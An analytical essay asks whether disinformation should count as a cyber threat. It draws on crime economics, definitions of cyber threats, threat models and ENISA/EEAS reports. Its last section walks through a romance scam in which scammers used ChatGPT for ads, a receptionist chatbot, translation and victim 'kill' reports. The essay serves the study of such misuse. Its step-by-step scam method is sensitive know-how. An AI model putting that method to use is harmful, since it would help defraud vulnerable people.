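# Disinformation as a Cyber Threat: What Scams and Extortion Predict about AI-Generated Fake Content

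## The cybercrime framework and the case for adding disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. States, political parties and swindlers forged letters and planted newspaper stories for centuries before the internet. The internet carried such material to more people, faster, and generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, has made it easier to fabricate. Computer security specialists, who usually deal with hacking, malicious software and online fraud, have argued for years over whether disinformation belongs on their list of threats. The case for including it rests on a comparison with fraud, extortion and theft, which moved online and flourished there. If disinformation is making the same move, the record of online crime should help specialists anticipate and contain it.

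Misinformation is false content spread by people who believe it, so a post can be disinformation when its author publishes it and misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert, effort to shift what a public believes or does, and disinformation is one of its tools. AI-generated fake content is text, images, audio or video that someone makes with generative AI and presents as something it is not. Deepfakes are the kind that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Disinformation and AI-generated fake content overlap only partly, since much disinformation involves no AI, and some AI-generated fake content, such as a cloned voice used to beg a grandparent for bail money, has no bearing on public opinion.

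### The argument from earlier crimes

Mazurczyk, Lee and Vlachos (2023) argue in *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI* that disinformation should count as a cyber threat. The three computer scientists circulated the piece as a preprint, and a revised version appeared as an opinion column in the March 2024 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine. They compare disinformation to scams, extortion and theft, which existed long before the internet and then acquired online versions that are "less risky for attackers yet more effective than their classical forms". The internet increased the scale and range of these attacks without changing their essence. Disinformation is also old, and online it reaches many more people, much sooner, than it did through newspapers and television. AI then makes it more believable, because people find fabricated images, speech and text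 hard to spot. They conclude that defenders should borrow from security practice, especially the use of several layers of defence.

"Disinformation 2.0" is the authors' name for the disinformation they expect AI to produce, which would be more targeted and personal, and faster to create and spread. They describe four methods. Adversaries could generate convincing fakes, subtly alter existing content so that detectors miss it, attack the detection systems so that false stories rise and real news sinks, or use AI to plan how a story spreads while keeping their automated accounts hidden. The preprint describes the resulting content as very difficult to distinguish from real news. The published column makes the stronger claim that it is "indistinguishable from genuine content", but offers no further evidence.

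The column offers little evidence, as one would expect of an opinion piece. Its only survey figure comes from a 2019 Lloyd's Register Foundation poll, in which disinformation ranked as internet users' top online worry, at 57%. The poll predates the current generation of AI tools, and it measured concern, which is a poor guide to how much harm people suffer. The criminologist David Wall made this point about online crime generally in *Policing Cybercrimes* (2007), where he described the level of cybercrime that individuals experience as quite low and the level they believe exists as quite high.

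Unlike the published column, the preprint also compares disinformation with phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that imitates a bank or employer to obtain passwords. Phishers mimic legitimate emails or websites, much as disinformers mimic legitimate news items or trusted people. Phishers moved from mass mailings to messages tailored to the victim, and Mazurczyk and colleagues expect disinformation to do the same with AI. They also note that a phisher wants one quick action, such as a click or a login, while a disinformer may work for years to change beliefs or sow distrust. Disinformers use technology to influence people, rather than using people to get into a technical system as ordinary attackers do.

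Both versions concede that disinformation, unlike other cyber threats, "is not necessarily expected to provide direct revenue". They add that it sometimes has, citing fake news planted to move share prices and the Macedonian websites that earned income from invented stories during the 2016 US election. The concession takes only two sentences, but it is important because profit explains much of why fraud grew online.

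### Wall's test

Mazurczyk and colleagues presuppose a distinction that criminologists had already drawn between old crimes that computers amplify and new crimes that computers make possible, though they do not use the criminologists' terms. McGuire and Dowling's *Cyber crime* (2013), an evidence review for the UK Home Office, gave the distinction its usual British form. A cyber-dependent crime is one that nobody can commit without a computer or network, such as spreading malicious software, hacking, or flooding a website with requests until it fails. A cyber-enabled crime is a traditional crime, such as fraud, that people can commit without computers but whose scale or reach computers increase.

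In *What are Cybercrimes?*, an article from the winter of 2004–05, Wall had earlier proposed sorting offences by what would happen to them if the internet disappeared. He called this the "elimination test" and later the "transformation test". If offenders would use the telephone instead, the computer was only a convenience. If the behaviour would continue with less volume and over a narrower area, Wall calls the offence a hybrid. If it would vanish altogether, he calls it a true cybercrime. Hybrids correspond roughly to cyber-enabled crime, and true cybercrimes to cyber-dependent crime.

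Most fraud is a hybrid. Mass-marketing scams used to arrive by letter or telephone, as McGuire and Dowling note, and email and social networks broadened their reach. Extortion is also a hybrid, since blackmailers can make their threats by letter. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, fits both categories because the locking is cyber-dependent and the demand for money is ordinary extortion. The boundary is not always clear. Wall at first classed phishing, like spam, as a true cybercrime, while McGuire and Dowling treat it as a type of cyber-enabled fraud.

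Disinformation is also a hybrid by this test. Without the internet it would still spread in print, on air and by word of mouth, but to smaller audiences. Some of the techniques that support it are cyber-dependent, though. Two of the four scenarios in *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI*, fabricating a story and doctoring a genuine one, have long offline histories, while attacking an automated detector and hiding a network of automated accounts require computers.

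The same test applies to AI. Without AI, but with the internet still in place, online disinformation would still exist, since people wrote false posts and edited photographs by hand for years. AI therefore amplifies an existing problem, roughly as the internet did with fraud, though how much it does so is an empirical question.

Classifying disinformation as a hybrid means only that the internet makes it larger and more widespread. It does not imply that the online form is more persuasive or less risky for the people who produce it. *Conclusions* (2024), the last chapter of the book *Networked Crime*, applies Wall's test to misinformation alongside fraud and extortion and finds that no field simply passes or fails. Digital networks give offenders access, concealment, ways to evade the law and the means of incitement, but they also offer protection to potential victims, and the outcome depends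 on how people use them.

Wall also sorts offences by what the offender does with the machine, which puts fraud and disinformation in different groups. Fraud falls under crimes that use computers to get cash, goods or services dishonestly. Wall does not list disinformation, but it fits best with crimes of content, where he puts hate material. He remarks that much of the material in that group may be politically offensive yet "not necessarily illegal". McGuire and Dowling left cyberbullying out of their review because it is not classed as a crime, and by the same rule they would have had to leave out lawful disinformation. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a broad review of AI's capabilities and dangers, makes a similar distinction. In the outline given by Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, scams, blackmail and extortion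 come under criminal activity, while influence and manipulation have a separate heading.

The comparison therefore depends on the claim that the internet and AI change the costs, rewards and risks of spreading disinformation in the way the internet changed those of fraud. It cannot rest on a shared legal category. The term "cyber threat" is not enough to justify it either, since most security manuals define that term by harm done through an information system.

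### The attacker's expected return

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way of writing such incentives down. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Criminals, on this view, differ from other people in their benefits and costs and need have no special psychology. If Y is the income from an offence, f the punishment, q the chance of conviction (Becker's own letter for it is p) and U the value the offender places on a sum, the expected utility is

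EU = q·U(Y − f) + (1 − q)·U(Y).

Suppose for simplicity that an extra pound is worth the same to the offender however rich he is. The expression then shrinks to Y − q·f, the income less the expected punishment. For a campaign aimed at many people, Y can be broken into its parts, and the attacker's expected return becomes

R = N·p·v − (F + c·N) − q·L

where

- N is the number of people the campaign reaches;
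- p is the share of them who comply, by paying, clicking, believing or voting as the attacker wishes;
- v is the attacker's gain from each person who complies;
- F is the fixed cost of setting the campaign up, whatever its size;
- c is the cost of reaching each further person;
- q is the chance of punishment;
- L is what the attacker loses if punished (Becker's f).

Cybercrime research uses a similar formula. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models a fraudster targeting a population of N people, a fraction d of whom will yield money. Each success brings a net gain G, and each failure loses the cost of the attempt, C. Attacking everyone returns N·(d·G − (1 − d)·C), which is positive only when d is greater than C/(G + C). This is the formula above with no fixed cost and no punishment, where p = d, c = C, and v = G + C (because Herley's gain is already net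 of the attempt's cost). A mass campaign therefore pays when p is greater than c/v. If one person in a hundred will fall for a scam, the net gain from each victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Spam can be profitable with only a few victims because an extra message costs almost nothing.

Becker defined an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", so v can include the satisfaction of damaging an opponent or the worth of a vote to a foreign government. The formula can therefore cover a disinformation campaign that earns no money. But this broad definition makes v hard to observe, and anyone can explain a persistent campaign after the fact by supposing that its sponsor valued the result highly. The comparison with cybercrime can be tested only through quantities that researchers can measure, such as money, audience, persuasion and prosecutions.

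Fraudsters also get clearer feedback than influence operations do. Herley's fraudster estimates from experience who will pay, and corrects the estimate when money arrives or fails to arrive. A sponsor who wants to shift opinion cannot check results this way, because beliefs are hard to observe and have many causes. Fraudsters who misjudge their targets go out of business, but an influence operation that does so can continue for as long as someone funds it, so its survival is weak evidence that it works.

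In Becker's model, L is the penalty for an offence, so the last term, q·L, is close to zero where disinformation is lawful, whether it is published online or on paper. Platforms do remove fake accounts, but *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI* describes how creators then simply redistribute the material through different accounts or domains. Such removals act as a running cost and belong with F and c.

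### Six predictions

If AI-generated disinformation follows the path of online fraud and extortion, six things should be true of it. The table links each to the formula and shows where it comes from, either the argument by Mazurczyk and his co-authors or the record of cybercrime.

| Prediction | Term | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Money drives the activity and creates a market of specialists | v, F | Reconstructed from the record of cybercrime |
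| 2. Reach grows as cost falls | N, c | Reach stated; the link to cost reconstructed |
| 3. The online form works better on those it reaches | p | Stated, as greater believability and persuasiveness |
| 4. The harm stays the same in kind | none | Reconstructed from the statement that the attack's essence is unchanged |
| 5. The attacker's risk falls | q, L | Stated of scams, extortion and theft; extended to disinformation by the parallel |
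| 6. Layered defence reduces the problem to a tolerable level | N, p, c | Stated, with spam as the model |

The prediction about money has to come from the record of past cybercrime, because the concession on revenue suggests the opposite. McGuire and Dowling found that the motives for cyber-dependent crime are largely financial, though protest, curiosity, revenge and boredom explain some of it. The profits supported a division of labour. Wall describes fraudsters working with spammers, and spammers buying lists of computers that hackers had already infected. Such specialists lower F for everyone else, since newcomers can rent what they would otherwise have to build. But Wall also observed that networked technology lets one person control a complex crime from start to finish. If AI strengthens that tendency, disinformation could become cheaper without a market of specialists forming around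 it.

Attackers contact more people when the cost of each contact falls. One more contact adds p·v to the attacker's return and costs c, so it is worth making whenever p·v exceeds c. As c approaches zero, it becomes worthwhile to write to everyone, even if only a few very gullible people will respond. For the same reasoning to apply to disinformation, c must be the whole cost of reaching a person, of which writing a post is only part. If AI makes posts nearly free while attention stays scarce, c may fall much less than the cost of producing text.

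The word "effective" in the third prediction is ambiguous. Online fraud may be more effective than postal fraud because it deceives a larger share of the people it reaches (a higher p), or only because it reaches far more people at a lower cost (a higher N, a lower c). The British surveys that McGuire and Dowling collected fit the second reading at least as well. In each of two surveys, about 3% of adult internet users reported losing money to fraudulent messages or fake websites, and in a 2006 survey of online and offline scams, 2% of adults reported being victims. McGuire and Dowling infer that the public mostly ignores such approaches. These figures do not measure p, because they are shares of people, not messages, and embarrassed victims under-report. But they give no sign that moving online made individual targets easier to fool.

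Herley shows that a fraudster may not want a more believable story. "Nigerian" emails promise a fortune in return for help or an advance payment, and each reply requires a good deal of further correspondence from the sender. Herley concludes that an absurd tale works to the fraudster's advantage because it drives away sceptics who would have wasted that effort and leaves the most gullible. The column assumes that more believable content has a greater effect. This is plausible for disinformation, where a convinced reader needs no further handling, but the history of fraud is not good evidence for it.

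The formula has no term for the fourth prediction, because R counts only the attacker's gains and losses. Becker defined the net damage from crime as the harm to society minus the gain to offenders. With theft the two are related, because the thief's gain is roughly the victim's loss. With disinformation they can differ widely. For example, a website owner may earn a little advertising money from a story that leads readers to refuse a vaccine. The statement that the "essence of the attack" stays the same is about method. A forged news story may use the same trick on paper and on a screen but do a different kind of damage once it circulates among millions of people, or once readers know that anyone can make one.

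Evidence from cybercrime suggests that online offenders face little risk of punishment. McGuire and Dowling report that UK businesses in four sectors told the police about 2% of the online crime they experienced, and that in an earlier survey only 1% of adult internet users who had suffered hacking or unauthorised access to their data had reported it. Between 2007 and 2012 the courts sentenced 88 people whose main offence fell under the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking and malicious software. That number understates enforcement, because prosecutors charge many online offenders under other laws, including the Fraud Act. Wall's account also suggests that q is low, because so few people take part in each offence that word of who did it is unlikely to leak out. None of this evidence directly compares online offenders with their offline predecessors. It applies to disinformation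 only where disinformation is punishable, since a risk that was already near zero cannot fall much further.

The sixth prediction is modeled on spam. *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI* says that decades of research have cut the amount of spam reaching inboxes, and that people should likewise expect only to reduce the impact of disinformation, not to eliminate it. McGuire and Dowling cite figures from the security company Symantec showing that spam fell from 89% of all email in 2010 to 69% in 2012. Part of the fall followed the closure of botnets, the networks of infected computers that sent much of the spam, so better filters were not the only cause. Even then, 52% of adult internet users named spam as their most common bad experience online.

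Filters and takedowns raise c, the cost of reaching each person, and a sender with thin profit margins gives up once c exceeds p·v. A government that places a high political value on each convert doesn't depend on such a margin, so it may keep sending after the same rise in c.

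## Whether disinformation meets the definitions of a cyber threat

Mazurczyk and colleagues base their case on a comparison with older crimes. Caramancion, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Missing Case of Disinformation from the Cybersecurity Risk Continuum*, instead checked disinformation against the definitions of a cyber threat in security manuals. They concluded that it fits and deserves recognition as "an official and actual cyber threat".

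### Five criteria and thirteen definitions

They compared nine earlier schemes for classifying attacks and chose five criteria. The threat agent criterion covers who causes the threat, their motive and goal, and whether they work inside or outside the organisation they attack. The attack vector is the path the agent uses to exploit the target's vulnerabilities. The target is the part the agent attacks, such as a network, a program or a user. Impact covers damage to systems and harm to users. Defence covers how people limit an attack and fix what went wrong.

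Disinformation qualifies more easily as a cyber threat when harm to users has its own entry. Of the nine earlier schemes, Caramancion and colleagues count eight that record effects on systems and only three that record effects on users. A scheme that followed the majority would have little to list under impact for disinformation.

They then compare disinformation with ten other threats, including phishing, malware, ransomware and the distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a website from many machines at once. In their table, disinformation comes from states and adversarial networks, aims to shape public perception, and spreads through advertisements, web searches and social media. It has much in common with phishing: states engage in both, public awareness helps against both, and both operate at the "application layer", the top level of the standard model of computer networking,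 where browsers and apps run. Denial-of-service attacks work on the lower layers that carry traffic.

The entries for damage to systems are less alike. Phishing leads to altered, damaged or stolen data, denial of service causes a network outage, and ransomware locks a machine. For disinformation, the entry is "Reputational and economic damage; systemic deception". Caramancion and colleagues define impact on a system as harm to the target's operations and to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. A damaged reputation may hurt a company's operations, but deceiving the public does not change the company's computers or files.

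They argue that disinformation has the "necessary elements" of a cyber threat, but something can have all of these elements and still not be one. Burglary has an agent, a way in, a target, an impact and a defence, yet it is not a cyber threat. The five criteria are a good way to describe an attack that everyone already accepts as a cyber threat, but they do little to settle a disputed case.

Caramancion and colleagues collected definitions of "cyber threat" from 13 manuals, glossaries and reports, and found disinformation mentioned in only two: the 2021 threat landscape report of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge* (CyBOK), an academic reference work. The definitions differ on the point that determines whether disinformation qualifies, although the paper's abstract describes the term's meaning as unanimous and, one sentence later, as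 "mostly consistent".

| What the definition requires | Whose definition | Does an ordinary false post qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data, its destruction, disclosure or modification, or denial of service | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); US Committee on National Security Systems; US utility regulators' association; Internet Engineering Task Force | No |
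| Harm to systems or data, or an attempt to compromise them | Australian and Canadian cyber security centres | No |
| Exploitation of a technology-based vulnerability | US bank examiners' council | No |
| Exploitation of a vulnerability, with no limit to technology | US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; CyBOK | Only if credulity is a vulnerability |
| A breach of security | SANS Institute, a training body | Depends on what "security" covers |
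| Potential harm of almost any sort | US Department of Homeland Security; ISACA, a professional association | Yes |
| No clear requirement | ENISA | Unclear, though the report covers disinformation |

Only four of the 13 definitions specify unauthorised access, modification or denial of service, and one of those four, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, also has a looser wording. Three more require harm to systems or data, or a technical weakness. An ordinary false post therefore falls outside seven of the 13. The NIST definition comes closer to covering such a post, because it counts damage to an organisation's image or reputation as harm. But the damage must occur through an information system, by one of the listed means, and someone who posts a lie about a company from their own account uses none of them.

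The two definitions that clearly include disinformation do little to support the argument. Homeland Security's is so broad that it also covers natural events such as floods. The two definitions that refer to vulnerabilities without requiring them to be technical are harder to judge. CyBOK calls threats "socio-technical" and gives poorly trained employees as an example. Security staff already treat a credulous employee as a weak point in phishing attacks, so it isn't absurd to treat a credulous public the same way. The difference, as Mazurczyk and colleagues noted, is that a phisher uses the employee to get into a system.

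### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Most of these definitions are based on three properties that information security aims to protect. A hospital's records have confidentiality if only authorised people can read them, integrity if nobody can change them without permission, and availability if doctors can open them when they need to. A stolen password threatens confidentiality first, tampering with a prescription violates integrity, and ransomware and denial-of-service attacks take away availability. The Canadian definition uses these same three terms.

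Disinformation can cause harm without compromising a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a man posts on his own social media account that a city's tap water is poisoned, knowing that it is not. The post may frighten thousands of people. Yet he logs in with his own password and reads nobody's private data, the platform stores and displays exactly what he typed, and everyone can still use the service.

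Now suppose he breaks into the water company's account and posts the same sentence there. Even the strictest of the 13 definitions covers this, because he has gained unauthorised access and added material the company never approved. Readers see the same false claim in both cases, though they have more reason to believe it in the second. The strict definitions depend on how the claim was posted.

### The cloned newspaper page

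A hypothetical example shows where disinformation and ordinary cyberattacks differ. Someone copies a newspaper's website to a lookalike address and promotes it on social media. In one version, the page asks subscribers to log in and records their passwords. In the other, it carries an invented story about a minister taking bribes. The table applies the criteria of Caramancion and colleagues to both versions.

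| Criterion | Page that steals passwords | Page with an invented story | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Anyone able to copy a website | The same | Yes |
| Goal | Entry to subscribers' accounts | A change in what readers believe | No |
| Vector | Lookalike address, spread through links and advertisements | The same | Yes |
| Target | Readers, as a way into their accounts | Readers | In part |
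| Impact on systems | An intruder can read and alter account data | None; the real newspaper's site runs as usual | No |
| Impact on users | Lost money or private information | A false belief about the minister | No |
| Mitigation | Browser warnings, blocking the address | The same | Yes |
| Remediation | New passwords | A published correction | No |

The entries that match concern delivery: who can do it, how the page reaches people, and how a defender might stop them from arriving. Those that don't match concern what happens afterwards. A new password makes the stolen one useless, while a correction may never reach the people who read the story, or may fail to convince them. (What kind of harm a false belief is, and how it compares with lost property, is a separate question.)

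Real campaigns have used the second version of the page. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) describes a Russian operation, Doppelgänger, that ran large networks of fake domains imitating real news outlets and bought advertisements to draw readers to them. When hosting companies and platforms took down its sites and accounts, it registered the sites again under different domain endings and moved to other hosts. Phishers use similar tactics, so a security team that tracks lookalike domains has useful skills for dealing with these campaigns, whatever it calls the content.

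### Stretching the definition or narrowing the cases

Disinformation can meet the stricter definitions if "integrity" covers public knowledge as well as data. On this view, a population's shared picture of the world is an information resource, and a successful lie corrupts it as tampering corrupts a database. Writers on "cognitive hacking" make a similar argument. *How disinformation might hurt your business*, an article in the trade journal *Compact*, uses the term for the use of computer systems, including social media, to change people's perceptions and behaviour. The article likens it to social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving up secrets or access, except that cognitive hacking uses some different tools and its attacks are mostly long-term investments whose damage is hard to undo.

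The analogy is partly right, but it breaks down when someone tries to test integrity. An administrator can test a file's integrity by comparing it with an authorised version, and somebody has the authority to approve changes. Public knowledge has no authorised version, and people revise it constantly without permission, often rightly. Before anyone can say that a post has violated the integrity of public knowledge, somebody has to decide what the public ought to believe. This may be easy for a forged document or an invented bribe, but it is much harder for a contested claim about a new vaccine or the causes of a war.

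The other option is to keep the definition as it is and count only the cases in which false content disturbs a system. For example, hundreds of thousands of households might receive a false message promising cheap electricity for one evening, and enough of them might switch on appliances when demand is already highest. If the extra load exceeds what the local equipment can carry, the supply fails, even though nobody has broken into the utility's computers. The attack resembles a denial-of-service attack because each household's demand is legitimate and only the total is too much, but it uses people instead of infected machines.

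This hypothetical message could reasonably be called a cyber threat because it attacks availability. The definitions cover potential harm, so it would count even if few households responded. One could still object that the electricity became unavailable while every information system kept working. The larger drawback of this approach is that it excludes almost everything that worries people about disinformation, such as lies about candidates, medicines or minorities. Boutemeur and colleagues report that after the European power outage of April 2025, a Russian operation called Matryoshka blamed the outage on the EU's sanctions against Russia. This case would not qualify, because the false content followed the outage and had no effect on the grid.

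Neither option justifies the conclusion that disinformation as a whole is a cyber threat in the sense that most manuals use. However, some disinformation campaigns include cyberattacks, a few could cause the same damage as one, and many share delivery methods with phishing.

### A threat model without a hacked system

Security methods may be useful to people who deal with disinformation even if it does not meet the definitions of a cyber threat. Mirza, Begum and colleagues (2023) explored this in *Tactics, Threats & Targets* by interviewing 22 experts from 19 organisations between July and November 2021. They included fact-checkers, academics, intelligence analysts and the trust-and-safety specialists who enforce platforms' rules. Many had no structured way to judge how serious a campaign was. One fact-checker said they predicted how far a rumour would spread "without thinking about it".

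Mirza and colleagues used the interviews to build a threat model, which in security work is a description of who might attack something and how. Their model covers the actor, the attack patterns, the channels and the target audience. For actors, they separate the sponsor who orders a campaign from the agents who spread it, and record whether those agents know what they are part of. They describe an audience by its demographic traits, digital literacy and the quality of the fact-checking available to it.

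The attack patterns are the most detailed part, with 15 tactics in six groups:

- **Flood:** spread a message in bulk through automated accounts or copied text.
- **Drown:** disrupt a debate with inflammatory posts, or hijack someone else's hashtag.
- **Counterfeit:** invent people, organisations, grassroots support or content.
- **Infiltrate:** get real journalists, politicians, influencers or ordinary users to carry the message.
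- **Evade detection:** slip past platforms' filters, corrupt the data that trains them, or pay real people to post.
- **Evade attribution:** hide the sponsor behind intermediary companies or public relations firms.

The experts most often described getting a message into the mainstream (11 experts), followed by fake people and organisations (10) and automated accounts (9). Only three mentioned deepfakes, though this figure predates current image and video tools. Of the 15 tactics, only corrupting training data clearly tampers with a system as the strict definitions require, and only one expert mentioned it.

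Mirza and colleagues then applied the model to six known campaigns. In one, fake accounts, some with AI-generated profile photographs, attacked the Belgian government's plan to limit Chinese firms' access to its 5G network. The campaign drew executives of the Chinese company Huawei into interacting with its posts. Mirza and colleagues recorded a corporate affiliation, simulated popular support, automated amplification and a western European audience, but named no sponsor because the evidence was insufficient. None of the tactics they listed involves breaking into a computer system.

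The exercise shows that a security-style model can describe very different campaigns in the same terms. It is unknown whether analysts who use the model make better decisions, because Mirza and colleagues filled in the six cases themselves. Their interviewees were all based in the Global North, and none came from a cyber-policing agency. Nine interviewees wanted a better way to measure a campaign's impact, which the model does not yet provide. The model's most important feature for the definitional dispute is that the target is an audience, so analysts can apply security methods without requiring an attack on a computer.

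### How agencies already classify it

Public agencies have treated disinformation as a cybersecurity issue without settling whether it meets the definition of a cyber threat. ENISA included it in its 2021 threat report and a year later published a joint study with the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The study, *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity* (Magonara and Malatras, 2022), uses the EEAS's preferred term, FIMI. It means a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that could damage a society's values, procedures or political processes.

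This definition identifies an attack mainly by manipulative behaviour rather than false content. It therefore avoids the problem with extending "integrity" to public knowledge, because an analyst can identify a network of fake accounts without judging whether their posts are true. However, it also means that FIMI and disinformation are no longer the same thing. FIMI may include a covert network that spreads true but embarrassing documents, but it excludes someone who spreads lies on their own.

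Magonara and Malatras coded 33 events from January 2020 to mid-June 2022 using two catalogues. ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists how intruders behave inside computer networks. DISARM, short for Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management, copies that structure for disinformation. It divides a campaign into tactics, such as developing content or maximising exposure, and lists techniques under each with a code. For example, T0085 is creating text-based content, and T0049.003 is using automated accounts to forward and repost content. A companion catalogue lists countermeasures.

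Neither catalogue was enough to describe the events on its own. Cyberattacks seemed more prominent in the early stages, when an operation acquires material or compromises accounts that will help spread it. Nobody had established who was responsible for about two thirds of the events, and attribution of the rest relied on cybersecurity analysis. These findings suggest that the two fields depend on each other more than the definitions imply. But ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, drew the events from its own collection, which probably contains more campaigns with a technical component than a random sample would. Magonara and Malatras present the results as a first indication.

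ENISA (2026) published the newest edition of its annual report in September, covering incidents from 2025. The report has separate chapters on foreign information manipulation, cybercrime, state-linked threats and hacktivism (politically motivated hacking), with fraud, data breaches and ransomware all under cybercrime. ENISA thus treats disinformation as part of the threat landscape but not as a branch of cybercrime. It uses parallel names for the groups responsible, calling those that break into systems "intrusion sets" and those that run influence operations "Information Manipulation Sets", and reports that both are using AI.

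The FIMI chapter of the 2025 edition is only loosely connected to the rest of the report. Boutemeur and colleagues analysed 4,875 incidents, but the diplomatic service separately supplied the material for the FIMI chapter. All of that material concerned activity with suspected links to Russia, and they warn against using it to infer general trends. The same caution applies to their finding that AI featured in 14.3% of the recorded cases aimed at EU bodies and member states' public institutions.

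In that edition, denial-of-service attacks, mostly by hacktivists, made up about 77% of recorded incidents. The most active group, the pro-Russian NoName057(16), caused almost no confirmed outages, which Boutemeur and colleagues take as further evidence that its attacks are partly an information operation. Such attacks meet every strict definition of a cyber threat, though their main effect may be publicity. A definition based on method therefore includes them in cybersecurity but excludes a forged news story that far more people read.

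Disinformation analysts have also begun to borrow STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression) from cybersecurity teams, who use this standard language to record an attack so that other organisations' software can read it. Magonara and Malatras urged disinformation analysts to adapt such formats instead of sending one another written reports, and work in 2025 explored the use of STIX for disinformation incidents. By March 2026, the glossary of the EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) included both STIX and "kill chain", the security term for the successive stages of an attack.

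For the cloned newspaper page, a STIX record could hold the fake address, the accounts that promoted it and the relevant DISARM codes. A team in another country could then search its own data for the same address. Shared codes also allow analysis across many cases. For example, *A Disinformation Attack Risk Awareness Framework* applies a data-mining algorithm to incidents collected by the DISARM Foundation, looking for combinations of techniques that are both frequent and risky. However, analysts seldom know how many readers believed the story, and no format can supply that information.

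### What the label changes

Agencies act within mandates, so classifying disinformation as a cyber threat can determine who works on it and who pays for that work. Under that classification, a cybersecurity agency can hire analysts to study disinformation, include it in exercises and request funding for both. Otherwise, the work may seem to belong to diplomats, election officials or media regulators. Classification also affects who has to prepare. European cybersecurity law singles out critical sectors such as energy and transport, and Magonara and Malatras argue that the media should be among them when it comes to information manipulation.

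Governments did not need a definition of "cyber threat" that covered false news before they could act against it. The EEAS, in *Information Integrity and Countering Foreign Information Manipulation & Interference (FIMI)*, calls FIMI a growing "security and foreign policy threat" and dates its own work to 2015, when member states asked it to address Russian disinformation campaigns. That was seven years before Caramancion and colleagues recommended a change to the manuals. The EU built this capability because governments were worried about Russia. A shared label probably matters more for routine cooperation, since two teams that record incidents differently will struggle to exchange them, though whether such exchanges reduce disinformation is a separate question.

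Critics object that calling disinformation a cyber threat turns speech into a security matter. Security staff rightly delete malicious software without asking whether it has any value, because nobody has a legitimate interest in receiving it. A false political claim, by contrast, may be lawful or mixed with opinion, and many of the people who repeat it may believe it. The EU itself describes the behaviour in question as "mostly non-illegal". An agency that treats it as an attack is therefore applying the language of defence to things that people are generally free to do.

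The usual reply, which partly answers the objection, is that agencies look at behaviour and foreign involvement, not opinions. A registrar can take down the cloned newspaper page because it impersonates a newspaper, without deciding whether the minister took bribes. But the definition of FIMI also covers proxies outside the foreign actor's own territory, and a citizen who sincerely agrees with a foreign government can be hard to tell from one who works for it. Nine of the experts interviewed by Mirza and colleagues had also identified actors tied to domestic political parties behind disinformation campaigns. A security agency cannot address this part of the problem without monitoring those parties, which means investigating the government's electoral opponents.

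The label "cyber threat" is easiest to defend when it covers only disinformation that relies on hacked accounts, impersonation or covert automation, because an investigator can establish these without judging anyone's opinions. It would then exclude a politician who lies under her own name and from her own account, even if many people believed her.

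## How fake content earns money in scams, extortion and paid deception

Prediction 1 is that money drives AI-generated disinformation and creates a market of specialists around it, as happened with online fraud. Scammers get their money from the people they deceive, but false content aimed at the public is usually paid for by someone else, such as an advertiser, other investors or a government, and some campaigns earn nothing. The prediction therefore has to be checked separately for each source of income, starting with scams, where the money is easiest to follow.

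### A scam in three steps

OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* divides a typical scam into three steps. The "ping" is the first contact, often a text message, a social media post or an advertisement. The "zing" arouses a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about a deal or alarm over an unpaid bill. The "sting" extracts the money. Swindlers followed the same pattern by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century.

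One of the report's cases, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", was a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia and very likely run from Cambodia. For the ping, the scammers had ChatGPT write ads for an invented dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They paid to show the ads on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who followed a link in the ads met an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

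The zing began there. Receptionist personas, run partly by people and partly by software, kept up an increasingly explicit conversation and steered the man to a fake dating platform. The platform showed profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-generated announcements about prizes that other clients had supposedly won. A "mentor" then took over and pressed him to complete a series of paid tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, each costing more than the last. For the sting, the scammers invented a final charge, such as a "verification deposit", to get one large payment that they called the "kill". Once he had sent as much as they thought he could, they blocked him.

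The scammers organised the operation like a sales company, with departments for lead generation, reception and supervision. They used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports that listed an estimated "kill" value in rupiah for each victim. Even with AI, they had to buy targeted advertisements to find victims, and OpenAI judged that these advertisements were a key driver of engagement.

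The scammers' messages suggest they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures because its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Workers have a reason to exaggerate when they report to a supervisor, but a business that plans its day around those reports needs them to be roughly right.

### How tiny response rates can pay

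Invented numbers show how the expected-return formula, R = N·p·v − (F + c·N) − q·L, works for a simple scam. Suppose a fraudster spends $5,000 on setting up and sends 1,000,000 messages at $0.001 each. One person in 100,000 pays, and each payer sends $2,000. The fraudster also runs a 0.1% chance of a punishment that would cost $500,000. Then

R = (1,000,000 × 0.00001 × $2,000) − ($5,000 + $1,000) − (0.001 × $500,000) = $13,500.

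Ten people out of a million have paid, and the campaign has made about twice what it cost. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the campaign | Expected return |
|---|---|
| None | $13,500 |
| Twice the share of people who pay | $33,500 |
| Twice as many messages | $32,500 |
| No set-up cost | $18,500 |
| Free messages | $14,500 |
| Ten times the chance of punishment | $9,000 |

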